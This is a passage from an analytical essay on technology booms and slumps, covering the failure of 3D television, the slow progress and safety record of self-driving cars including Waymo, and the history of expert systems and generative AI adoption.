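Shipments in 2013 were two thirds higher than DisplaySearch had forecast in April 2010. Judged by that forecast, 3D television would have looked like a success, but broadcasters gave up on it that same year. ESPN announced in June that it would close its 3D channel, and its statement blamed "limited viewer adoption of 3D services to the home" (Digital TV Europe, *ESPN to drop 3D channel*, 2013). In July the BBC said it would stop making 3D programmes for three years from the end of 2013, and in August the Australian broadcaster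 Foxtel closed its 3D channel. A few channels lasted longer, including a German one that closed in 2017 and a Chinese test channel that closed in 2018.

Manufacturers took longer to stop. The American company Vizio dropped 3D in 2013, Samsung in 2016, and LG and Sony in 2017, according to the CNET article *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead*. In America, 3D sets fell from 23% of spending on televisions in 2012 to 16% in 2015 and 8% in 2016. Worldwide shipments probably held up longer because of Chinese manufacturers such as Skyworth, which included 3D in 45% of the sets it made in 2013.

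As late as October 2012, *What's wrong with 3D* (Suciu, 2012) reported a DisplaySearch forecast of around 180 million 3D sets in 2019. By 2019, no major manufacturer had made one for two years.

### Shipments and viewing

Shipments and availability were poor measures of how much 3D television Americans watched. Next TV's *ESPN Shutting Down 3D Channel at Year's End* reports that ESPN 3D was available to about 75 million households. According to Nakashima, 6.9 million American sets could show 3D in 2012, but fewer than 115,000 homes were watching any 3D channel at a given moment. At most, about one 3D set in 60 was tuned to a 3D channel, though some owners may have been watching 3D discs instead. The audience was too small for Nielsen, which measures American television viewing, to draw useful conclusions about which programmes people preferred.

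Companies that advertised on ESPN 3D had their advertisements repeated in 2D on other channels to reach an audience that could be measured. ESPN's Bryan Burns expected 3D viewing to grow as more people bought 3D sets, and pointed out that high-definition television had also gone about five years without proper audience figures.

The comparison with high definition was reasonable but wrong. Someone with a high-definition set and service sees a sharper picture without doing anything else. To watch in 3D, every viewer has to put on glasses each time, so a household can own a 3D set for years and never use the feature.

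Shipments are also a poor measure of demand when buyers can't easily avoid a feature. In 2012 a typical 42-inch 3D set in America cost about $900, $200 more than a basic one, but Nakashima notes that the extra money usually also bought smoother motion and a better backlight. The price difference therefore didn't show how much buyers were paying for 3D. In a 2012 Australian survey, 78% of viewers said high definition was very or extremely important when they bought a set, while 16% called 3D a key reason, according to The Conversation's *3D television is dead, so what next?*.

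The Conversation's *Third time unlucky for 3D television* reports that 12% of Australians owned a 3D set in 2014, up from 10% a year earlier, even though no Australian broadcaster was still showing 3D programmes. Internet-connected televisions were becoming popular, and many of them happened to include 3D.

The BBC offered 3D programmes to an estimated 1.5 million British households with suitable sets. About half of them watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, but fewer than 5% watched the children's drama Mr Stink or the Queen's Speech in 3D that Christmas. Advanced Television's *BBC puts 3D on hold* (2013) quotes Kim Shillinglaw, the BBC's head of 3D, calling 3D viewing "quite a hassly experience in the home". The drop in viewing suggests that most owners were able to watch in 3D but rarely thought it worth the trouble.

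### Why people stopped watching

**4K** came too late to explain why 3D television lacked viewers. A 4K screen has four times as many pixels as a high-definition one, and manufacturers promoted it as the next reason to upgrade. But Information Display's *Tablet PC and Smartphone Displays Converge* puts 4K sales at only 2 million sets in 2013, at an average price of more than $3,000. By then, ESPN and the BBC had already decided to stop broadcasting in 3D. Information Display forecast 4K sales of 14.5 million sets for 2014 and 31.9 million for 2015, and such growth would help to explain why manufacturers later lost interest in 3D. LG's Tim Alessi told CNET that the company wanted to focus on features with "much more universal appeal", such as better contrast.

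Cost doesn't explain well why people who already owned a 3D set didn't use it. Suciu found that interest stayed flat even as prices fell. Watching discs did cost extra. Glasses could be $50 a pair, a 3D player $120 and each film about $27, so a family of four starting with no glasses might have paid nearly $350 to watch its first film. But the BBC's programmes required no 3D player or discs, and polarised glasses were cheap.

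The shortage of programmes was a problem for 3D television. At the end of 2010, only 40 films and shows were on sale in 3D on Blu-ray. ESPN produced about 140 events a year, fewer than three a week, and the satellite company DirecTV cut its 3D channel to part-time in 2012, partly because it was showing so many repeats. Filming in 3D took two cameras for every position and sometimes twice the crew, which was hard to justify for a tiny audience. The shortage resembles the coordination problem with hydrogen cars, where nobody wants to commit first, except that ESPN and the BBC did commit, with popular programmes, and the viewers still didn't come. More programmes would have raised viewing somewhat, but probably not enough to pay for themselves.

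3D television caused discomfort in a minority of viewers. In *Balance and coordination after viewing stereoscopic 3D television*, Read, Simonotto and colleagues (2015) showed 433 people a film in 2D or 3D and found no clear harm to balance or coordination. Headaches and eyestrain were more common. About 24% of those who watched in 3D reported some ill effect, compared with 9% of those who watched in 2D through 3D glasses and under 2% of those who watched in 2D without glasses. This suggests that 3D itself bothered about 14% of viewers, though the groups differed in age and education. In *Viewing 3D TV over two months produces no discernible effects*, Read, Godfrey and colleagues (2016) found no lasting damage to eyesight.

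Still, 14% matters more in a living room, because families watch together and one person with a headache is enough to make everyone switch back to 2D. If the risk is independent for each person, the chance that 3D bothers at least one member of a family of four is 1 − 0.86⁴, or 45%.

**Glasses** explain more, but not because they were heavy or needed charging. Polarised glasses solved both problems, and Satellite Markets' *Demand for 3D TV on the Rise* gives forecasts that polarised sets would grow from 39% of 3D panels in 2011 to 48% in 2013. Broadcasters still gave up on 3D. Polarised 4K sets then fixed the remaining fault in the picture, its low resolution, by showing each eye half of their 2,160 rows, which is enough for full high definition. A CNET journalist thought LG's 2015 model had finally perfected 3D, but the share of American TV spending that went on 3D sets halved the following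 year.

Cinema audiences accept glasses because they are there to do one thing for two hours, but people watching television at home talk, cook and look at their phones. The benefit of 3D is also smaller than it first seems. Technology and Society's *Why Did the 3D Revolution Fail?* (2017) points out that perspective, shadows and overlapping objects already give a flat picture most of its depth, and that operators of military drones use large 2D screens. Once the novelty wears off, even a slight nuisance such as wearing glasses can outweigh the remaining benefit.

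This also fits the households that enjoyed their free sets. They liked 3D when they chose to watch it, but watching once a week is too little to support a channel. Other viewers were less keen. In a 2011 survey of 1,300 Americans who had seen 3D television, 38% rated it 3 out of 10 or lower, twice the share that rated it 8 or higher.

### Earlier booms

3D had come back several times before. John Logie Baird, one of the inventors of television, demonstrated a 3D version in 1928. During the Second World War he told a British government committee that 3D would come into universal use and would raise the cost of making a set by about 25%. The committee's 1945 report left 3D out and recommended a sharper picture, much as manufacturers later chose 4K.

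In the early 1950s, American cinemas were losing customers to television. Weekly attendance fell from 83 million in 1946 to 46 million in 1952, according to Zone's *The CinemaScope Rebound*. In November 1952, *Bwana Devil* opened in 3D. It cost about $323,000 and earned $5 million, and the studios rushed to copy it. Film Comment's *3-D or Not 3-D?* counts only about 160 3D films released before its publication, most of them made in 1953 and 1954.

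The boom lasted less than two years. Cinemas had to run two projectors in sync, and viewers got headaches when the projectors drifted apart. Wakeman reports in a History.com article that customers demanded refunds and that studios stopped requiring 3D screenings by October 1953. *Three Times as Thrilling* (2008) quotes an advertisement that called CinemaScope, a wide-screen rival, "The Modern Miracle You See Without Special Glasses". Studios tried 3D again in the early 1980s. *Jaws 3-D* earned $88 million in 1983 on a budget of $18 million, but that revival soon faded too.

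By 2010, 3D had been revived repeatedly, with better technology each time, and digital projection had ended the trouble with two projectors. But no revival had kept an audience once the novelty had gone. The revivals showed only that people will pay to see 3D occasionally and that studios and manufacturers try it when they need something new to sell, so they were not good evidence that it would eventually succeed.

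### What is left, and what a recovery would have taken

3D survives in cinemas. It brought in 19% of box-office revenue in 2011, and although the number of new 3D films fell from 39 that year to 28 in 2014, the second Avatar film earned about $2.3 billion in 2022, much of it from 3D tickets. Surgeons who operate by remote control use 3D displays because they need to judge depth precisely. Enthusiasts can still watch 3D films at home with a projector or a virtual reality headset. 3D television still failed, even though 3D pictures have these niche uses.

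To recover, 3D television would have needed at least a set that worked without glasses for several people sitting anywhere in the room. Technology and Society describes displays that could do this by tracking viewers' heads and directing a picture to each eye. Samsung showed a 110-inch glasses-free prototype in 2015, but a reviewer quoted by The Conversation said it made him feel sick. Programmes would also have had to become much cheaper to make in 3D.

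People might not have wanted 3D television even without the glasses. Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld games console from 2011, showed 3D without glasses and sold well. Two years later Nintendo released a cheaper version that played the same games in 2D only, and some of its later games for the console hardly used the 3D effect. The comparison with television is imperfect, because the 3DS has a small screen whose 3D effect works from one position, but it suggests that glasses were not the only reason people lost interest.

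## Self-driving cars

Plenty of people wanted self-driving cars, but for years nobody could build one that was safe without a driver. 3D televisions had the opposite problem, since millions of people bought them but hardly used the 3D feature. Most of the companies that tried to build self-driving cars have closed or sold their projects. Waymo, which Google's parent company Alphabet controls, is still operating and now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities.

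The industry grades automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car needs no driver but works only under set conditions, such as a mapped city without snow. A Level 5 car could go anywhere a person can drive. During the boom, promoters often talked as if the two would arrive together.

### Promises from 2015 to 2019

The promises of the boom are easy to check, because most came with a date and some with a number.

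| Made in | Company | Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Tesla | "Complete autonomy", according to its chief executive, Elon Musk | About the end of 2017 |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels or pedals, in large numbers, for ride services | 2021 |
| September 2016 | Lyft | Self-driving cars to provide most of its rides | 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | A large robotaxi service in dense cities, run by its subsidiary Cruise | 2019 |
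| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day | About 2022 |
| April 2019 | Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 |

All six deadlines passed without the promised result. Even now, Waymo provides half a million rides a week, which is about 7% of a million rides a day.

Test drives had encouraged the optimism. Google's cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 with only 11 crashes, but trained operators sat ready to take over. A car that needs a human to take over every 5,000 miles can seem almost finished to a passenger, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would need 800 takeovers a week at that rate.

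### The slump

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

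Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota the following year. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed with billions of dollars, closed in October 2022.

Industry executives as well as journalists were pessimistic about self-driving cars. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who closed his driverless lorry company Starsky Robotics in 2020, wrote that supervised machine learning "doesn't live up to the hype". Bloomberg Businessweek's headline in October 2022 was "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". Later that month Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, explained Argo's closure by saying that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". Farley's judgement has proved more accurate than the headline because he was talking only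 about profit and scale.

Cruise seemed to be an exception until October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

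### Rare situations

Rare situations, rather than ordinary driving, held back self-driving cars. A robotaxi typically finds its position on a detailed map, while neural networks identify cars, people and signs using data from its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The software then predicts where everything will move and chooses a path. This works well when the scene resembles those used in training, but less well in unusual situations, such as when a woman is pushing a bicycle across a dark road or lying under the car.

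A simple example shows why testing removed so little of the danger. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average, so it meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles will meet only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. Even if engineers fix all 95, the cars will still meet an unfamiliar situation about every 11,000 miles. After 50 million miles, the fleet will have met all but about seven kinds. In reality some situations are far rarer than others, but the example shows how progress can look hopeless for years and then speed up once a company has enough cars on the road.

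### How many miles it takes to show safety

Serious crashes are also rare, so it takes a great many miles to show that a car avoids them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, it has to go so far without a death that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

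(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

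Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the car's true death rate were 20% lower, a test of 5 billion miles would have an even chance of detecting the difference, and one of 11 billion miles an 80% chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is valid in general but hardly affects this case, because the car would cause about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, enough for the bell curve to work well. The figure of 275 million miles doesn't use the bell curve.

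Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so detecting a change in the injury rate takes fewer miles. Large improvements also take fewer miles to detect than small ones. By RAND's method, detecting a 20% fall in injuries takes 161 million miles, while an exact calculation for an 80% fall gives about 8 million. In a 2016 statement quoted by Automotive Fleet, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. She was right about deaths but too pessimistic about injuries. By December 2023, Waymo (2023) could report 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after just over 7 million miles.

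### Waymo through the slump

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The yearly mileages below come from the company's running totals and from crash rates in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives the number of rides for 2025.

| Year | Driverless miles | Rides | Areas open to the public |
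|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74,000 | | 1 |
| 2021 | About 0.3 million | | 1 |
| 2022 | About 0.6 million | | 2 |
| 2023 | About 9 million | Over 700,000 | 3 |
| 2024 | About 40 million | Under 5 million | 3 |
| 2025 | About 120 million | 15 million | 5 |
| 2026 | About 100 million by June | Over 500,000 a week | 13 to 15, depending on the count |

Bloomberg's October 2022 headline that self-driving cars were "going nowhere" was already wrong when it appeared, because members of the public had been riding in Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix for two years. But those cars had covered fewer than a million miles without a driver, too few to prove much about safety.

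Growth has since slowed. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026 at that rate. The actual figure in February 2026 was 400,000. Waymo announced 500,000 in late March and, according to FutureSearch, has given no higher number since. If mileage in the second half of 2026 matches the first half, the year's total will be about two thirds higher than in 2025, when mileage tripled. However, the mileage figures cover only five areas, so they miss growth in the newer cities.

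### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo regularly updates a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Up to June 2026, its cars had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. They had been in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. All these figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

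Waymo counts its own crashes from reports required by federal law, and human crashes from police records. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. People don't report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

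Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the report of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had been in 64 crashes that met this standard in 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

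The two studies agree closely on injuries overall, and their injury rates for human drivers nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but not in San Francisco. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's estimate of the human rate there is about 4.6 per million miles, while the IIHS estimate is 1.3. This is probably because the IIHS averaged the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the crowded streets where its taxis work. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, but it also makes the cars look safer, with a 90% reduction in injuries in San Francisco compared with 76% on the IIHS figures.

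Nobody was inside the Waymo in nearly half of the 64 crashes, which lowers the injury rate because there were fewer people to hurt. But crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate in empty cars too. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or exhausted, so the comparison shows that replacing typical drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent injuries, but not that the cars drive better than a careful, sober person.

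Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. According to Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none over that distance was unremarkable. Its mileage must have passed RAND's 275 million in July 2026, but those miles included fatal crashes. In at least two, both in 2025, another vehicle ran into a Waymo. The company accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

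### The freeway ban of November 2026

Crash rates also leave out bad driving that hurts no one. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026 over such driving. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) cites the state's concern about "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and Waymo's reply that the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

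Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, so it no longer offered them anywhere. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026. It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls that require only software changes. One is for cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and the other is for cars that don't stay stopped when a police officer directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo had installed a fix for the hand signals but was still developing one for the closed lanes.

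The cars' driving into closed lanes is more worrying because Waymo had already tried to prevent it. In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might drive in construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

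Roadworks are common, but every site has a different layout, and workers and police can give directions that override the map. Waymo's cars also share the same software, so they can all make the same mistake at the same place. A careless human driver who enters a closed lane endangers the workers there, but the next driver will probably notice the cones.

### Who is paying for it

Alphabet kept Waymo going through the slump, as Meta has done with virtual reality, because its main business earned enough to cover years of losses. Ford and General Motors spent billions too, but gave up. Waymo's managers also had data showing that driverless mileage was multiplying while the injury rate stayed low. That helped Waymo raise outside money, including $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and a $5 billion loan in October.

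Passengers seem willing to pay a market price. In 2025 Obi, a company that compares ride prices, found that Waymo rides in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, several dollars more than Uber or Lyft. At 500,000 rides a week, each of Waymo's 4,488 cars averages about 16 rides a day, which at $20 a ride would bring in about $116,000 a year. That could plausibly pay for the car, charging, cleaning and remote staff, but Waymo doesn't publish those costs.

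Waymo's fares are nowhere near covering its full costs. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Some of that loss comes from other businesses, and some from research and expansion into new cities. Still, if each ride left $5 after running costs, Waymo would need about 30 million rides a week to cover a loss of that size, about 60 times as many as it gives now. The service therefore does not yet count as unsubsidised use.

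Waymo's backers may still do well, but most of the industry's money went to companies that did not last. An investor who put equal sums into Uber's self-driving unit, Argo, Cruise and Waymo in 2018 would have been right about the technology and still seen three of the four projects close or change hands. Counting closures would have been a poor way to judge whether robotaxis could work, because one company's success was enough to show that they could.

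### What has arrived and what has not

Driverless ride services now work in mapped cities, several years later than General Motors and Ford promised and mostly without their involvement. Baidu, one of the Chinese companies running similar services, reported a peak of 250,000 driverless rides in a week in October 2025, the same number Waymo had reached that April. The following month, Pony.ai said its newest cars were breaking even in Guangzhou, counting the cost of each car and its operation but not the company's research. If that holds up elsewhere, robotaxis could cover their costs in China first.

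No company yet sells a private car that can drive itself anywhere. Tesla has come closest, with software that relies on cameras and does not use lidar. It opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without one. Waymo already ran a limited service of this kind. At that time, eight years after Musk's first deadline, the software Tesla sold to car owners was called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and still required the driver to watch the road.

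## Artificial intelligence: expert systems and generative AI

Artificial intelligence has been through several booms. In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement with hand-written rules, and most suppliers soon got into trouble. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or computer code on request, entered Gartner's Trough of Disillusionment in 2025 while its use was still growing fast. For both technologies, it helps to ask separately whether the technology works, whether companies profit from using it, and whether investors get their money back.

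An earlier slump began in the 1970s. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the failed companies of the 1980s, describes how James Lighthill's 1973 report strongly criticised the work of British university laboratories. The Science Research Council cut their funding, and the field took about ten years to recover in Britain. Researchers later called such periods "AI winters", and expert systems ended the first one by giving companies a product to buy.

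### How XCON configured a computer

The American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique. About a fifth of orders lacked a necessary part. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the assemblers. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose program became known at DEC as XCON.

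XCON had a store of rules, a working memory that held the facts of the current order, and an interpreter that applied the rules to the facts. In one example, simplified from McDermott's *The Formative Years*, if the program is fitting modules into a box, the next module connects terminals, and a suitable slot is free, then the program checks for space on the cabinet's panel.

The interpreter compared every rule with the working memory, chose one whose conditions held, and carried it out. This changed the working memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle. If an order included a disk drive but no controller to run it, one rule added a controller. The controller then lacked a slot, which made a second rule match. Because every slot was full, a third rule added another set of slots. The program completed the order even though nobody had written a procedure for that combination of parts.

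The first version of McDermott's program had 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Five months later it had about 750, so the special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details that human editors didn't work out.

A typical order took about 1,000 steps, so XCON made one mistake in roughly 4,200 steps. Even that low error rate could spoil nearly a quarter of the orders. To have a 90% chance of getting all 1,000 steps right, XCON could make only one mistake in about 9,500 steps, assuming mistakes are independent.

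The system performed worse in the factories than the test had suggested. From May to December 1980, employees filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some reports came from bad data or from people who had misunderstood a correct answer, but about two fifths of the reports concerned wrong or missing rules.

DEC kept correcting XCON, and according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, the program came to configure almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year. DEC had many orders, and its experts could agree on whether a configuration was right. McDermott also admitted to some luck. He had nearly started with an older range of computers that had more than ten times as many components, and he thought XCON would probably not have survived at DEC if he had.

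### The cost of keeping rules up to date

Polit, a DEC employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for such work.

By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) judged XCON's performance satisfactory but found it increasingly difficult to change. DEC was already writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

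New products explain many of the changes. The difficulty also came from interactions between rules. When several rules matched, the interpreter selected the most specific one, so a new rule could displace an old one in situations its author had never considered. A set of 750 rules has about 280,000 pairs that might conflict, and a set of 6,200 has 19 million. McDermott had grouped the rules by task, so most pairs never competed, but someone still had to know which ones did.

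DEC could afford this. If each change took two days of a specialist's time at $400 a day, the yearly cost would be about $2.5 million, a tenth of what XCON saved. A company with equally complicated products but a twentieth of DEC's orders would have spent as much and saved only $1.25 million. XCON's success was therefore real but hard to copy, and other companies could learn little from it about whether to build their own system.

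### The collapse of Lisp machines

Many expert systems used Lisp, a programming language that represents both programs and data as lists. Lisp programs needed a lot of memory, and ordinary computers of the 1970s ran them slowly. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) therefore designed a computer for the language, called the Lisp machine. In *Symbolics, Inc.*, Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues give the example of a short program that took 576 bits on an ordinary computer, DEC's PDP-10, and only 160 on an early Lisp machine.

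Symbolics, which mostly came out of the same MIT laboratory, sold its first Lisp machine in 1981 and became the market leader. Its product sales fell by 45% in two years.

| Symbolics' financial year | Products | Training, consulting and other services |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million |

General-purpose workstations were taking sales from Lisp machines. *Re: Symbolics stock* (Horton, 1988) reproduces an engineers' newspaper article reporting that Symbolics, a Lisp machine maker, had lost money for six quarters in a row. The best Lisp machines still ran Lisp faster, but they cost more than $50,000, and workstations were far cheaper. Texas Instruments, the second-largest supplier, responded with a Lisp board inside an Apple Macintosh for $15,000 to $25,000.

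Part of the demand had also come from the American government's "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, which paid for many expert systems projects. Graylin and colleagues put most of the blame on Symbolics itself, which designed its own chips, operating system and e-mail program, ran its own factories, and never settled on what it was trying to become. Better managers might have kept it in business longer, but they would still have been selling a $50,000 machine to people who could do the job on a cheaper one. Even a programmer who loved Lisp no longer needed a Lisp machine, so the collapse of this market was weaker evidence against expert systems than it looked.

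### What survived, and what replaced it

The companies that sold expert systems software were in trouble too, and the people who ran them still disagree about why. Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting several of them held in California that year. Ed Feigenbaum, who co-founded two of the companies, recalled that the president of Fujitsu's laboratories had asked him to tell the Americans "it's too hard to get the knowledge." Doug Lenat said that the tools were too complicated, and that customers began by switching off the advanced features. Paul Harmon, who had published a trade newsletter, thought there had never been enough demand. He pointed out that suppliers for personal computers and for mainframes faded at about the same time, although many of them had no academic founders who could be blamed for the decline.

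Brad Allen's account may be the most useful for judging other booms. His company, Inference, was making a million dollars a month in sales soon after it launched its product. He called this "an illusion because it was all early adopters". Once those customers finished experimenting, they decided the software was too expensive or they could do the work themselves. The early sales reflected curiosity about the software, and the government provided some of the money for them.

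Customers who had found a good use for expert systems were happier than the suppliers. Around 1990, the newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies* reported that companies using the technology had grown steadily more confident for three years. For *Early Expert Systems* (1995), Gill telephoned to find out what had happened to systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, about a third were thriving and most of the others had fallen into disuse.

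Gill found that most of the abandoned systems had failed because users hadn't accepted them, developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than for technical or economic reasons. But a system that stops being useful when its developer leaves is hard to maintain, which is a fault of the technology as well as of the managers.

The market for expert systems was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use. The survey could count only systems that somebody had written about, but even several times 440 would fall far short of the promise that every large company would run a few.

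The method survived best as "business rules" software, which banks and government agencies use to apply procedures such as the conditions for a loan. Harmon recalled that Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on such rules. The rules are easier to collect than an expert's judgement because companies have usually already written them down.

Artificial intelligence as a whole recovered through programs that learned from examples, so nobody had to interview an expert and write rules. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces much of speech recognition, which used this approach, to statisticians and engineers, many of whom did not think of themselves as artificial intelligence researchers. Neural networks later took the approach much further. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learns to predict the next fragment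 of text from the thousands before it. IBM's trigram model did something similar using only the previous two words. By learning to predict enormous quantities of text, a large language model picks up much of the knowledge that the builders of expert systems had tried to collect by hand.

Anyone who predicted in 1990 that artificial intelligence would recover was right, but expert systems did not recover with it, and shares in Symbolics were worthless even to investors who had correctly predicted the field's recovery.

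### Gartner declares a trough

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2024 Gartner judged that generative AI had passed the Peak of Inflated Expectations. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting ‘Trough of Disillusionment’* quotes Gartner's explanation that the technology had, in most cases, "yet to deliver its anticipated business value".

The Economist expressed similar doubts that August, in the column that estimated how often technologies recover. Share prices of the Western companies leading the boom had fallen 15% in a month. According to official figures, only 4.8% of American businesses were using artificial intelligence to produce goods or services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. The doubts were fair given those numbers, but a year later the share in the same survey had risen to nearly 10%.

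Gartner put generative AI in the trough on its 2025 chart (BigDATAwire, 2025). In its October 2026 announcement, Gartner gave no position for generative AI and called the value companies were getting from artificial intelligence "uneven". It said concern had moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

The table compares these placings with OpenAI's growth. OpenAI announced the user numbers, most recently in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and the revenue figures come from press reports. Annualised revenue is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12.

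| | Gartner's placing of generative AI | OpenAI's weekly users | OpenAI's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Past the peak | 200 million | About $3.4 billion |
| Summer 2025 | In the trough | 700 million | About $12 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | None in the announcement | 1.2 billion | About $50 billion |

Google's Gemini app also grew, passing a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, October 2026).

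Generative AI never really went through a trough of low expectations and low investment. In the same June 2024 report, Gartner noted that investment in artificial intelligence had reached a new high, and Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* (2025) mentions "continued, steady investment in and adoption of AI". But companies became less satisfied with their own projects. One of Gartner's analysts described the trough to clients as the place where people find out whether they can make something work. Generative AI was in a trough in that sense, but an investor waiting for the prices and user numbers of a slump would not have seen them.

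### What the models can do

The Remote Labor Index is one of the better tests of economic usefulness because it uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, video and data analysis. Reviewers decide whether a client would find the AI program's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best program succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

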